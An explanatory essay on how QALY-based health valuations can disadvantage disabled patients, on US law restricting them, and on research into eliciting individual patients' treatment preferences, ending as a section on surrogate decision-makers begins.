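Even accurate weights can count against disabled patients. Suppose a heart drug costs £350,000 per patient and adds ten years of life. A man would spend those years in full health. A woman with a permanent impairment would give up three years in ten to be rid of it, so her own trade-off gives a utility of 0.7. The drug yields 10 QALYs for him at £35,000 each, and 7 for her at £50,000 each. A health service that would pay up to £40,000 per QALY would fund the drug for him but not for her, and she would die.

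In 1987 the British philosopher John Harris called this *double jeopardy*. The woman already has the impairment, and it also weakens her claim to have her life saved. The paper *Does a patient's health potential affect the social valuation of health services?* describes the problem in terms of *health potential*, the best health a person can achieve. A heart drug can't raise the woman above 0.7, so the years it gives her will always count for less than his.

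Agencies seldom compare two patients like this. They normally assess a drug for everyone with the disease, so wheelchair users with heart disease get the same decision as everyone else. Double jeopardy is a greater danger when the disease itself is disabling, as muscular dystrophy is, because everyone who needs the life-extending drug has a low utility score.

Peter Singer and three colleagues defended QALYs against Harris in 1995. They asked what people would choose if they cared only about themselves and did not know whether they would be disabled. Suppose there is enough of the heart drug for only one of the two patients, and you have an equal chance of being either. You can expect 5 QALYs if the man always gets the drug and 4.25 if a coin toss decides. A self-interested person would choose the rule that favours the man, so Singer and his colleagues think the rule is not unfair to the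 woman.

This reply works only if the woman herself would give the figure of 0.7. If it comes from people who overestimate how bad her impairment is, the sum of 4.25 is wrong and the advantage of favouring the man shrinks. Even if the figure is hers, her willingness to trade three years for a cure shows how she compares two lives she might lead, not that she has less to lose by dying than the man has. Harris thinks that everyone who wants to go on living has an equal claim to do so. Those who choose behind Singer's veil of ignorance also accept a rule under which the woman always loses, whereas the coin gives her an even chance, and we can't settle by arithmetic whether that difference matters.

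*The QALY is ableist* observes that the problem is worse for states with negative utilities. On the new British table, keeping someone in the worst state alive for ten years comes to −5.67 QALYs, so even a free treatment would count as a harm. Defenders of QALYs usually answer, as the article notes, that most people would give up some of their lifetime for better health, so a year in poor health must be worth less than a healthy one. That explains why a utility might be below 1, but it doesn't justify treating someone who wants to live as better off dead.

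### What the repairs cost

Several measures are designed to keep the useful part of the QALY without giving less weight to disabled people's added years. The National Council on Disability, an independent agency that advises the President and Congress, describes six alternatives to the standard method, two of which closely resemble the QALY.

The *equal value of life years gained*, or evLYG, comes from the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), an American non-profit that assesses whether drugs are worth their price. It counts improvements in quality of life as usual during the years a patient would have lived anyway, but gives every added year the same weight, regardless of who the patient is or how healthy they are. *Health years in total* adds length and quality instead of multiplying them. Each added year counts as 1, and any change in utility counts separately over all the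 years the patient lives with the treatment.

Suppose a disabled patient has three years to live at a utility of 0.5. Drug X gives her two more years in the same state. Drug Y gives her the same two years and also raises her utility to 0.8 for all five years. The last column shows a patient in full health who gains two years. For simplicity, the evLYG row weights each added year at 1, though ICER uses a slightly lower figure.

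| Measure | Drug X | Drug Y | Two years in full health |
|---|---|---|---|
| QALYs | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| evLYG | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Health years in total | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |

Under both repairs, the two years that Drug X adds to the disabled patient's life count as much as two added years for someone in full health. The evLYG does this by ignoring the quality of the added years. It counts Drug Y's improvement in the first three years but not in the last two, so the difference between the drugs falls from 1.5 to 0.9. A third drug that gave her two extra years of constant nausea would get the same credit for those years as Drug X, so the evLYG would be a poor guide if she had to choose between the two.

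Health years in total restores the full difference of 1.5. It counts each of the two years that Drug Y adds as 1.3, with 1 for being alive and 0.3 for the improvement. Oddly, a year at a utility of 0.8 therefore counts for more than another patient's added year in full health. The total may be a reasonable compromise between fairness and efficiency, but it no longer represents a trade-off that the patient would make.

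Neither repair changes the source of the weights. *Drug Cost-Effectiveness Assessments Require Standards for Rigor and Inclusion* makes this criticism of the evLYG, which still relies on utility measures such as the EQ-5D to measure improvements in quality of life. The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund (DREDF), an American legal advocacy group, goes further in *ICER Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021), arguing that using QALYs is unlawful even alongside the evLYG. An insurer who receives both figures can still act on the QALYs.

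### Checking the published analyses

In *Do QALY-based CEAs discriminate against disabled patients?* (CEAs are cost-effectiveness analyses), Ma, Neumann and colleagues (2026) tested in two ways whether QALYs tend to put disabled patients at a disadvantage. They first constructed five theoretical scenarios, in which a treatment affected quality of life or survival differently, and compared the QALYs gained by disabled and non-disabled patients. They found no systematic bias. Which group gained more depended on how much the treatment changed utility and length of life in each.

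They then searched a registry of published analyses for studies of rheumatoid arthritis, type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease. In 9 of the 11 they found, the disabled subgroup did better on at least one measure. It gained more QALYs, each QALY cost less, or the treatment was "dominant", meaning it both saved money and improved health.

For example, if a hypothetical arthritis drug raises a severely disabled patient's utility from 0.4 to 0.7 and a mildly affected patient's from 0.8 to 0.9, the disabled patient gains three times as many QALYs each year because she has more room to improve. But if a different drug extends both patients' lives by two years without improving their arthritis, she gains 0.8 QALYs and the other patient gains 1.6.

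The study is therefore a good answer to the claim that QALYs always count against disabled people. It doesn't answer Harris's objection, which concerns treatments that save a life but leave the disability unchanged. Treatment can often relieve or prevent disability in the three diseases studied, and 11 analyses are too few to represent the whole field. A lack of built-in bias also doesn't rule out what philosophers call *indirect discrimination*. *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination* defines this as a policy that doesn't directly discriminate but disadvantages a group out of proportion to the benefits for others. A QALY limit could meet that definition for people with muscular dystrophy but not for people with arthritis.

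The result may also depend on the weights that disability-rights advocates reject. If patients rated life with severe arthritis at 0.7 untreated and 0.8 treated, the drug in the example would gain them only 0.1 a year, no more than it gains the mildly affected patient. When the public rates a disability as worse than it is, treating it also looks more worthwhile. The 9 out of 11 might therefore be lower with better weights, so people who think the current weights are wrong can't take reassurance from it.

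### The ranking as an insult

Koch's commentary also makes an objection that better numbers could not resolve. He thinks the research shows a lack of respect, presumably unintended. The researchers treat disabled people's satisfaction with their lives as a puzzle to be explained by a mechanism such as adaptation or a focusing illusion, though nobody asks why healthy people are satisfied with theirs. Koch avoids the word "disability", which he finds prejudicial, and writes of "persons of difference". He says everyone adapts to changes in life, and compares learning to live with difference to a long marriage, whose rewards a teenager new to dating can't easily imagine.

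A common reply is that a utility ranks states of health, not the people in them. A woman who takes a painkiller ranks being free of pain above being in pain, but she does not think less of anyone whose back hurts. This seems right when the ranking is her own, but it is less convincing when an official table gives a negative number to somebody else's life, especially if that number affects whether the person gets a drug. It is hurtful to be told that other people consider your life worse than death, even if their survey was well designed.

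A time trade-off requires a person to compare her life with one in full health. Even when well meant, the question can presuppose too much, because someone who has been blind since birth may not regard sight as missing from her life. An adviser does not need to ask it if no available treatment would let her see.

### Two more years for a disabled patient

Suppose a woman has lived with a high spinal cord injury for twenty years and now has cancer. She would live about three years without treatment and about five with it. She and her doctor agree that the burden of treatment is as bad as losing 0.8 of a year in full health. If *w* is the utility of her life with the injury, the treatment gains her 2*w* − 0.8, so it is worth having only if *w* is above 0.4.

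An adviser who assumes that *w* is 0.35 gets a result of −0.1 and advises against treatment. The woman rates her life at 0.8, which makes the result +0.8, so she would want the treatment. She and the adviser would disagree about any treatment with this burden that added between one year and about 2.3 years. The adviser could make this mistake without being hostile to disabled people. The 0.35 could come from a table, or from the kind of guess that the emergency staff made. A language model could pick up the same guess from its training text without ever stating a number.

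The adviser's calculation may contain a second mistake. Suppose the burden is mainly lost time, about ten months in hospital when she can do nothing she values. A healthy person would lose 0.8 of a healthy year, but this woman would lose 0.8 of a year of *her* life, which is 0.8*w*. The gain is then 2*w* − 0.8*w* = 1.2*w*, so the treatment is worth having for anyone whose *w* is above 0. An adviser who uses the healthy person's figure for the burden and the low utility for the extra years has discounted the benefit of treatment but not its burden. If the burden is pain or nausea, a fixed deduction is more reasonable, because pain may be as bad for her as for anyone else.

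The disability-rights objections do not all apply here with equal force. The complaint about misjudged weights applies fully, since the adviser's weight of 0.35 is the only reason for the bad advice. Harris's double jeopardy objection concerns unfairness between patients, and here no other patient gains if the woman goes without treatment. Singer's defence doesn't help the adviser for the same reason, since it may justify giving a scarce drug to someone else but not talking her out of treatment she could have. The objection about disrespect applies if the adviser assumes a low valuation without asking her, but hardly if it uses her own.

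The evLYG and health years in total, both fixes designed for budget decisions, would lead to the right advice for her only by luck. Each would count her two added years as 2 and value the treatment at +1.2. They would lead to the same advice for another patient with the same injury who, after years of thought, rates her own life at 0.35 and would prefer to avoid the treatment. A fixed weight of 1 protects patients from an adviser's prejudice, but it also overrides the judgment of patients who disagree with it.

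That other patient's low figure still needs a closer look before anyone acts on it. Albrecht and Devlieger's interviews suggest it may have more to do with her surroundings than with her spinal condition. If she rates her life at 0.35 because she can't get carers at weekends or the lift in her building is broken, fixing the problem might raise her utility above 0.4, and the treatment would then be worth having. An adviser who accepted her answer at once could be treating poor social support as a reason for a shorter life.

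### What American law forbids

American law has restricted these calculations more than most countries' laws have. In 1992 the federal government rejected Oregon's plan for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Oregon wanted to cover more people by ranking treatments and paying only for those above a cut-off. The ranking drew on a telephone survey in which Oregonians rated how bad various symptoms and limitations would be. Federal officials objected that the survey turned stereotypes about disability into policy, in conflict with the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. Oregon removed the quality-of-life ratings, and the federal government approved a revised plan the following year.

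The Affordable Care Act of 2010 explicitly bars a federally created research institute from using a cost per QALY, or a similar measure that discounts a life because of disability, as a threshold for what care is cost-effective or recommended. The provision, quoted in a comment letter from the Asthma and Allergy Foundation of America, AAFA (2023), also stops the health secretary from using such a threshold to decide what Medicare, the programme for older and disabled people, will cover. In 2022 Congress gave Medicare the power to negotiate some drug prices, but forbade it to use evidence in a way that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable.

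A 2019 report by the National Council on Disability linked QALYs to medicine's long history of devaluing disabled lives. *Moving to Personalized Medicine Requires Personalized Health Plans* reports that the Council called for a moratorium on the use of QALYs in Medicare and Medicaid, arguing that they undervalue both treatments that extend disabled people's lives and treatments that reduce the effects of disability. The latter claim is harder to reconcile with Ma and colleagues' results.

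Two federal rules from May 2024 apply more directly to patient care. One, under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, covers organisations that receive money from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), including most hospitals. Its section *Value assessment methods* (2024) forbids them to deny or limit services using any tool that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability". The ban includes tools used under contract or licence, so a hospital could not avoid it by buying an AI system from someone else. Families USA (2024), a consumer health group, read the proposed version as covering only life extension. On that reading, an analyst may still use utilities to measure improvements in quality of life.

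If a hospital's AI system used 0.35 for the woman with the spinal injury and steered her away from treatment, it would be discounting life extension because of her disability. It is less clear whether that would count as denying her a service, since she could ignore the advice. A system that used her own answer would presumably be permitted, because its advice would depend on what she wants and not on her diagnosis, but the text does not say so.

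The other rule, under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, concerns software more directly. *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* forbids health organisations covered by the Act from using such tools to discriminate on grounds including disability. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools with input variables that measure disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. That duty suits a risk score with a field for disability better than a language model that reads a patient's notes and has no such field, although the general ban would still apply to the model.

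Both provisions were still in force in late 2026, but the rules around them had changed. Seventeen states sued over the Section 504 rule in 2024, and most later dropped out. The remaining states objected to its requirement to serve disabled people in the community rather than in institutions where appropriate, though they asked the court to strike down the whole rule. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the law contains no such requirement, and the two sides settled. Texas, Alaska, Florida and HHS's *Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) lists every provision they wanted removed, and the one on value assessment is not among them. The judge granted the motion on 23 September, according to DREDF. He dismissed the states' other claims but left them free to sue again.

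A separate case removed only the gender-identity parts of the Section 1557 rule in October 2025, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rest remains in force. Enforcement is less certain. Health organisations had to comply with the duties on decision-support tools by 1 May 2025, but that spring the American College of Radiology reported that a reorganisation and the removal of online guidance had made HHS's intentions unclear. ASTP/ONC, the federal office for health technology, has also proposed to stop requiring AI "model cards", which describe how a model works, in the health-record software it certifies. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* presents this as a way to cut developers' costs, but the change would also make it harder for a hospital to find out whether a tool uses disability as an input.

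Congress has considered a broader ban, which would keep QALYs out of coverage and payment decisions in all federal health programmes. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do this in February 2024 on a party-line vote, as the Pink Sheet reported, but it did not become law. Its successor, the *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025*, had made no progress by June 2026, a year after its introduction.

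Even that bill is about what public programmes pay for. The rule on decision-support tools is the closest American law has come to regulating the advice an AI model gives a disabled patient, and it covers the hospital or clinic that uses the model. If the woman with the spinal injury asked a chatbot the same question at home, probably neither of the 2024 rules would apply.

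## Asking the patient who has to decide

The adviser who assumed a utility of 0.35 for the woman with the spinal injury could have asked her. Asking is hard because patients facing a serious medical decision are ill, often frightened and sometimes short of time, and their options rarely resemble the choices in a time trade-off question. Since the 1970s, researchers have studied how to ask such patients and whether their answers are good enough to guide treatment.

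### The risk of dying now

In the 1970s, patients with an operable lung tumour could have surgery or radiation. Surgery offered a better chance of being alive five years later, but some patients died from the operation. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed such patients and found them very reluctant to risk dying immediately. When the researchers combined these attitudes with survival data, radiation came out as the better treatment for several of the patients, although five-year survival alone would have favoured surgery for all of them.

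Survival figures from a later experiment by McNeil's group show why those patients were not being irrational. Of 100 people who have surgery, 10 die during or soon after the operation, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. Of 100 who have radiation, nobody dies during treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five. If deaths are spread evenly between those dates, the average patient lives 2.83 of the first five years after surgery and 2.87 after radiation. The whole advantage of surgery comes after those five years, so someone who mainly cares about the next year or two has good reason to choose radiation. The plain QALY formula doesn't capture this preference because it gives near and distant years equal weight.

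McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) then studied a choice between length and quality of life. For a cancer confined to the vocal cords, removing the larynx kept about 60% of patients alive for three years but took away their normal speech. Radiation preserved speech but kept only 30 to 40% alive. The researchers interviewed 37 healthy volunteers (12 firefighters and 25 business executives) and calculated from their answers that about 20% would choose radiation to keep their voices. If three-year survival stands in for length of life, radiation offers half to two-thirds as much life as surgery. It is therefore the better choice only for someone who gives life without normal speech a utility below a break-even point of 0.5 to 0.67.

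In the letter *Speech and Survival*, Wise, Fried and colleagues objected that none of the volunteers had cancer of the larynx. The objection was fair, but *Impact of a laryngectomy on quality of life*, a later study of laryngectomy patients, found the same figure: 20% would give up some life expectancy to keep their voice or their earlier quality of life. By contrast, 46% of the health professionals in the study thought their patients would make this trade. The agreement between patients and volunteers may be partly luck, since the questions differed and a sample of laryngectomy patients would leave out people who refuse the operation. Even so, the professionals' views were a poor substitute for asking the patients.

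### The same odds in two wordings

A patient's answer can also depend on how someone describes the odds. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) asked 238 outpatients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some participants read how many people out of 100 would be alive at each point, and others read the same information expressed as how many would have died.

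Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, report that 18% of participants chose radiation over surgery when they read survival figures, and 44% did when they read death figures. The wording affected experienced doctors as much as patients. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to nothing feels like a bigger improvement than raising the chance of survival from 90% to 100%. *Describing treatment effects to patients*, a review of 40 experiments on how people respond to medical information, found that participants were about 1.5 times as likely to prefer surgery when they saw survival figures as when they saw death figures.

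McNeil's team found two other effects that have had less attention. Participants chose surgery more often when they knew which treatment was which, and when they read average life expectancies instead of the chances of surviving to each date. An average doesn't show the early deaths that the lung cancer patients in the 1978 study were anxious to avoid. An adviser who tells the invented patient only that option A offers "six years" could be leaving out the same risk of early death.

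In *Numbers do not add up!*, Macchi and Zulato (2021) suspected that many people simply misread the death figures. In the original wording, 10 people die during surgery, 32 have died by one year and 66 by five years. These are running totals, but a reader might add them up and get 108 deaths among 100 patients. Readers are unlikely to make this mistake with survival figures, because the 68 people alive after a year are obviously some of the 90 who survived the operation.

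Macchi and Zulato repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan and found a larger effect than in 1982. Of those who read survival figures, 81% chose surgery, compared with 20% of those who read death figures. Students of medicine and statistics did no better than the rest. They then gave another 180 students either the original wording or a version that listed only the new deaths in each period, with 10 people dying during treatment, 22 more by one year and 34 more by five years.

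| Wording | Chose surgery after reading survival figures | Chose surgery after reading deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original running totals | 64% | 22% |
| Figures that add up | 73% | 71% |

With the clearer wording, the framing effect disappeared. In a third experiment, 430 adults all read about deaths. About half of those who saw the running totals thought the numbers were wrong, compared with 11% of those who saw the clearer version. Of the people who chose radiation after reading the running totals, 45% said they chose it because it worked better in the long run, although it works worse.

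This probably does not explain every framing effect in medicine. Macchi and Zulato mention a small earlier study that found one even when the deaths were listed separately for each period. But if the shift in preferences comes largely from bad arithmetic, advisers can write the numbers more clearly and check that the patient has understood them. They would have a harder task if it came from a deep fear of loss, because they would have to decide which frame brought out the patient's real preference.

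An adviser could also give both sets of figures. *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* found that participants who saw survival and death rates together leaned towards surgery, as did those who saw only survival rates. This may not mean that showing both biases the choice. If people misread the death rates, the survival rates may be correcting the mistake, which would produce this pattern.

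### What very ill and very old patients answer

In later experiments, McNeil mostly asked people to imagine an illness. Other researchers have asked hospital patients time trade-off questions about their own health, using a horizon of one year instead of the usual ten. *Health values of the seriously ill* reports on 1,438 patients at five American medical centres, about half of whom could expect to die within six months. On average, they considered a year in their current health worth 8.8 months in excellent health, a utility of 0.73.

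Few patients were near that average. The median was 0.92, 35% would give up no time at all, and 9% would trade a year in their current health for two weeks or less of excellent health. Suppose each patient had been offered either twelve months in their current health or nine months in excellent health, a smaller version of the invented patient's choice. A program using the average of 0.73 would have recommended the nine months to everyone, and more than half of the patients would have disagreed.

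Patients aged 80 or older were even less willing to trade time for health. *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older* (Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues, 1998) reports interviews with 414 patients, whose average utility was 0.81. Only 31% rated their quality of life as excellent or very good, yet 69% would give up at most one month in twelve for excellent health. The Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say* reports that 41% would give up no time. Another 6% would trade a year in their current health for two weeks or less of excellent health.

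Patients' ratings of their quality of life only weakly predicted how much time they would give up to improve it. The correlation was 0.28, so the ratings accounted for about 8% of the variation in the trade-offs. Patients who were more depressed tended to give up more time, but that relationship was equally weak. An AI that uses a patient's quality-of-life rating to infer how much time she would give up will therefore often be wrong.

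Relatives did not know the answers either. Tsevat's team also interviewed the patients' *surrogates*, mostly spouses or adult children, who would make decisions if the patient could not. On average the surrogates put the patients' utility only 0.05 too low, but one in five underestimated it by at least 0.25, or three months in twelve. In the study of seriously ill patients, surrogates' estimates averaged 0.08 too low. Relatives who make this mistake will be too ready to give up time on a patient's behalf.

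These patients were well enough to be interviewed and to understand the question. Tsevat's study left out people who had entered a hospice or did not speak English, so we can't know from it what they would have said.

*Understanding the treatment preferences of seriously ill patients* (2002) reports very different results. Its 226 participants, all aged 60 or over with cancer, heart failure or chronic lung disease, considered treatments they would die without. Almost all (98.7%) would accept a treatment that involved little burden and restored their current health. Of those who would accept it, 11% would refuse if the treatment meant a long hospital stay, many tests and invasive procedures. If they would survive with a severe physical disability, 74% would refuse, and 89% would refuse if they would survive with cognitive impairment. Participants were also less willing to accept a treatment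 that might leave them impaired than one that might kill them.

So patients who would barely give up a month to improve their current health would often choose death over a future disability. This is probably partly because Tsevat's patients were valuing their own health, while these participants were valuing a state described to them. Like the emergency staff who imagined a spinal injury, some of the 74% may have misjudged how they would come to feel. But someone with severe cognitive impairment may no longer be able to give a new answer, so what she says beforehand has to count for more.

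Patients' answers also depend on the format of the question. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people (median age 84) for 24 weeks. At each interview, only 32 to 43% rated extending life as important, while 68 to 89% rated comfort, independence and most of their other goals as important. Most of Tsevat's patients refused to trade time for health, although these ratings alone would suggest that people in their eighties would do so readily. A person can sincerely rate extra life as unimportant and still not want to give up any of the time she has left.

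### Whether the answers last

An adviser can't safely rely on what a patient said last month if she changes her mind every week. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 studies covering 5,711 patients. Researchers had asked the patients at least twice about their goals (such as living longer or being comfortable), treatments such as resuscitation, or where they wanted to die. In 10 of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their answer. Murali and colleagues conclude that doctors should prepare patients and families to decide when the time comes rather than rely on wishes recorded in advance.

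The review counted a patient as unstable if she changed her answer even once, so the finding is less alarming than it looks. Suppose patients have a one in five chance of giving a different answer each time someone asks again. A study that asked twice would find 20% of them unstable, and a study that asked five times would find 59%, although the patients were equally changeable in both. Murali and colleagues found that instability rose by about seven percentage points with each extra interview. They interpret this as a sign that preferences are highly dynamic, but random error in the answers would produce the same pattern.

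Some of the changes did have identifiable causes. In one study, patients who felt hopeless were more likely to move towards quality of life as their goal. In another, patients with a mistaken idea of their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment. An adviser can do something about changes like these. If a woman wants everything done because she believes the treatment could cure her, the adviser should explain what it can do before asking about her trade-off.

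Time trade-off answers seem steadier on average. The seriously ill patients who survived gave values 0.06 higher after two months and 0.08 higher after six, and Tsevat's patients gave values 0.04 higher after a year. Survivors had probably recovered somewhat, and an average can stay steady even when individual answers change a lot in opposite directions. But a change alters the advice only if the patient's utility crosses the break-even weight. If the invented patient's utility falls from 0.95 to 0.85, she should still choose option A, but a fall from 0.78 to 0.72 would reverse the advice.

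### Decision aids and values clarification

Doctors have tried several ways of building a patient's values into a consultation. The most ambitious strictly followed decision theory. *A patient decision aid to support shared decision-making on anti-thrombotic treatment* (Thomson, Eccles and colleagues, 2007) reports on a trial in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. They were deciding between warfarin, which prevents clots but can cause serious bleeding, and aspirin.

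*Medical communication and technology*, a study of videos from the trial's consultations, describes the trial's original three arms. In the first, a doctor gave advice from paper guidelines. In the second, a computer program showed the patient her own risks and benefits under each drug. In the third, an extended version of the program also used a standard gamble to measure her utilities for the relevant health states. It then entered these into a Markov model, which calculates how a patient is likely to move between health states over time, and showed her the result to discuss with the doctor.

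In principle, this calculation from a patient's own utilities and risks is exactly what the economists' theory recommends for her. But the researchers abandoned the standard-gamble arm during the trial. *Qualitative methods in a randomised controlled trial*, by Murtagh, Thomson and colleagues, reports the evidence behind that decision, which came from sitting in on sessions and interviewing 30 participants aged over 60. Since the evidence was not an early count of medical outcomes, the problem was presumably with how patients coped with the exercise. The case is a warning to anyone who plans to have a chatbot administer standard gambles to elderly patients at home.

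Most decision aids attempt something simpler called *values clarification*, an exercise that helps a patient work out what matters to her in a particular decision. An implicit exercise describes the options and encourages her to think about them, while an explicit one has her do something, such as rate or rank their features. Holly Witteman and colleagues concluded in a 2021 review, *Clarifying values*, that patients who did explicit exercises were more likely to make choices that matched their stated values. The evidence was strongest for exercises that measured a patient's preferences numerically and showed her how well the available options matched them.

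A group from ISPOR examined these numerical exercises more closely in August 2026. *A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification*, by van Til, Peay and colleagues, found 50 studies. Thirteen were experiments that compared groups, and only 9 of those randomised the participants. Only 10 of the 50 studies involved patients who were making the decision at the time. Most of the others involved people who had already decided, might face the decision one day or happened to be available.

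Sixteen studies used *adaptive conjoint analysis*, the most common method. The patient ranks and rates the features of treatments, then chooses between hypothetical treatments, and software selects which ones to show her based on her earlier answers. Ten studies used simple ratings. Nine used the *analytic hierarchy process*, in which she compares two features at a time and says how much more one matters than the other. The exercises took from three minutes to half an hour or more. Patients generally liked them, although some found them complicated or did not see the point.

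Whether the exercises improve decisions is much less clear. Van Til and colleagues call the evidence limited and mixed, and they found no method better than the rest. The usual measure was *decisional conflict*, which is how uncomfortable a patient feels about her decision. Seven studies compared an exercise with something else on this measure, and at most three found less conflict than with an implicit exercise or educational material. None of the three studies that tested adaptive conjoint analysis, the most popular method, found an overall benefit.

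Decisional conflict is also a doubtful target. A patient may feel comfortable with her choice because she has thought carefully, or because a confident adviser has told her what to do. Measuring whether her choice matches her values has a similar problem. In one trial by Witteman's group, participants made choices that matched their ratings more often if the program had shown them which options fitted. The program may have helped them see what their values implied, or they may have just followed its suggestion. If the ratings were inaccurate, the program would have led people to the wrong option while improving its score on how well choices matched values.

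Van Til and colleagues could not confirm Witteman's earlier conclusion that showing patients more about their own preferences brings their choices closer to their values. Asking patients may still be useful, but researchers have not yet shown which structured exercise, if any, works better than a good description of the options and time to think. Many exercises may also leave out part of the trade-off. Jager, Herscu and colleagues report in *Patient Preferences for Treatment Benefits in Solid Metastatic Cancers* that only 58% of 38 preference studies of advanced cancer included overall survival as a feature, and 63% included quality of life. Questions copied from a study that lacked either one could not show how a patient weighs them against each other.

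### A value set for one person

A newer method, *online elicitation of personal utility functions* (OPUF), produces a value set for each person instead of one for a whole country. Respondents answer direct questions about the parts of a utility, much as in the English pilot by Devlin and colleagues.

A respondent first weights the dimensions of health. Suppose she divides 100 points between the five dimensions of the EQ-5D-5L according to how much it would matter to go from no problems to the worst level, and she gives 35 of them to pain. She then rates the levels within each dimension. If she places severe pain 80% of the way from no pain to extreme pain, severe pain accounts for 0.35 × 0.8, or 28%, of the distance between full health and the worst possible state. Finally, she anchors the scale by comparing the worst state with being dead. If she puts the worst state at −0.2, on a scale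 where dead is 0 and full health is 1, the whole distance is 1.2. Severe pain then lowers her utility by 0.28 × 1.2, or 0.34, so her utility for severe pain with no other problems is 0.66. The same arithmetic gives her utility for each of the other 3,124 states.

Now suppose another respondent gives the same weights and ratings but would much prefer the worst state to death, and puts it at 0.3. The distance from full health to the worst state is then only 0.7, and severe pain lowers utility by 0.20, to 0.80. If the invented patient's impairment were severe pain, she should choose option B based on the first respondent's answers and option A based on the second's. The two respondents agree on how bad pain is compared with other problems, and their answers lead to different advice only because they disagree about how the worst state compares with death.

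*Exploring Health Preference Heterogeneity in the UK* (2024) used the method with a non-representative sample of 874 members of the British public. The researchers built a personal value set for each respondent and tested it on three choices they had not used to build it. The value sets predicted 78% of these choices correctly, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This is encouraging for a short online survey, but about two in every nine predictions were still wrong. Unless the test choices involved death or lives of different lengths, the result is also little evidence of how well the anchoring step works, and that step matters most when a patient has to weigh years against quality.

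The personal value sets varied greatly, and demographic characteristics explained only a small part of the variation. Tsevat likewise found that hardly any clinical or demographic facts predicted how much time a patient would trade for better health. An adviser who knows a patient's age, sex and education therefore still has to ask what trade-off the patient would make.

Patients can manage the method too, at least with help. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (*Developing a patient-based utility value set for the EORTC QLU-C10D*, 2025) used it in face-to-face interviews with 305 cancer patients at two Chinese hospitals. Problems with physical functioning, pain, daily roles and emotions lowered utility most, while fatigue, nausea and bowel problems lowered it less. Just over half of the patients (56%) said they would choose the worst state over death. In the larger Chinese survey described earlier,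 cancer patients' average value for the worst state was slightly below zero, which taken literally means that death is preferable. But if the two groups of patients were alike, most of those surveyed would also choose the worst state over death.

### Questions an AI could ask

These studies suggest how an AI might ask the question in conversation, but none of them tested an AI. People, questionnaires or conventional software asked the questions, and the closest thing to an AI was adaptive software that chooses each question based on earlier answers. The studies don't show how patients respond when a language model asks the same things, so the suggestions below are inferences.

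The AI should start from the patient's real options. In the *threshold technique*, which van Til and colleagues describe, a patient chooses between two treatments, and the interviewer then makes the one she rejected more attractive until she changes her mind. Researchers have used it with lung cancer patients, including some who were making the decision at the time. The invented patient would first choose between six years with her impairment and four and a half healthy years. If she picks the healthy years, the AI could ask whether she would still do so if the other option offered seven years, or eight. If she would switch at six and a half, her choice is close, and a better estimate of her prognosis would be worth getting. If she would not switch even at ten, a better estimate would hardly matter. This method doesn't require her to imagine the worst possible state of health or compare it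 with death, and it doesn't assume that a year is worth the same whenever it comes.

Starting from real options also gives her the right time horizon. Tsevat and colleagues asked people in their eighties about one year, which makes more sense for them than ten. In another American study, which NEJM Journal Watch summarises, 180 seriously ill hospital patients imagined having at most five more years and chose between futures that differed in length and in the amount of intensive treatment. Someone who has been in intensive care, as 58% of these patients had, can judge the burden of a hospital stay from experience. Since people react separately to the burden of treatment, the result and the odds, an AI should describe each of them rather than combine them into a single number of good years.

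The AI should give the odds as both survival and deaths, in figures that add up to 100%. The evidence for this comes from people who were imagining an illness. A language model composes each answer afresh, so it could describe surgery to one patient by how many people survive it and to the next by how many die, without anyone intending it. Developers could fix the wording of the numbers in advance and leave the rest of the conversation unscripted. The AI could also ask the patient how many people out of 100 she thinks would be alive after five years with each treatment, which would have exposed the mistake that Macchi and Zulato found.

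Finally, the AI should ask again with the options in a different order, after a few days if the decision can wait. Several of the studies repeated their questions after weeks or months to measure change, but they didn't test whether a second conversation leads to better decisions. If the patient chooses the six years on Monday and the four and a half on Thursday, the AI should show her both answers and ask what changed, not average them. She may have had a bad night, learned something about the operation, or realized that she doesn't much mind which she gets.

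## Predicting the preferences of a patient who has not stated them

Some patients cannot answer questions about their treatment. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* reports that at least 70% of deaths in American intensive care units follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and that only about 5% of patients can make that decision themselves. If a patient has left no written instructions, a surrogate, such as her husband or daughter, usually decides. Under the *substituted judgment* standard, the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. The surrogate therefore has to predict the patient's choice, and researchers have measured how well surrogates do this and whether software could do better.

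### How often surrogates predict correctly

An unconscious patient can't say whether her husband predicted her wishes correctly, so researchers recruit pairs of patients and surrogates who can both still answer. The patient reads a scenario, such as one in which a stroke has left her in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine, and says whether she would want a particular treatment. Her surrogate separately predicts her answer.

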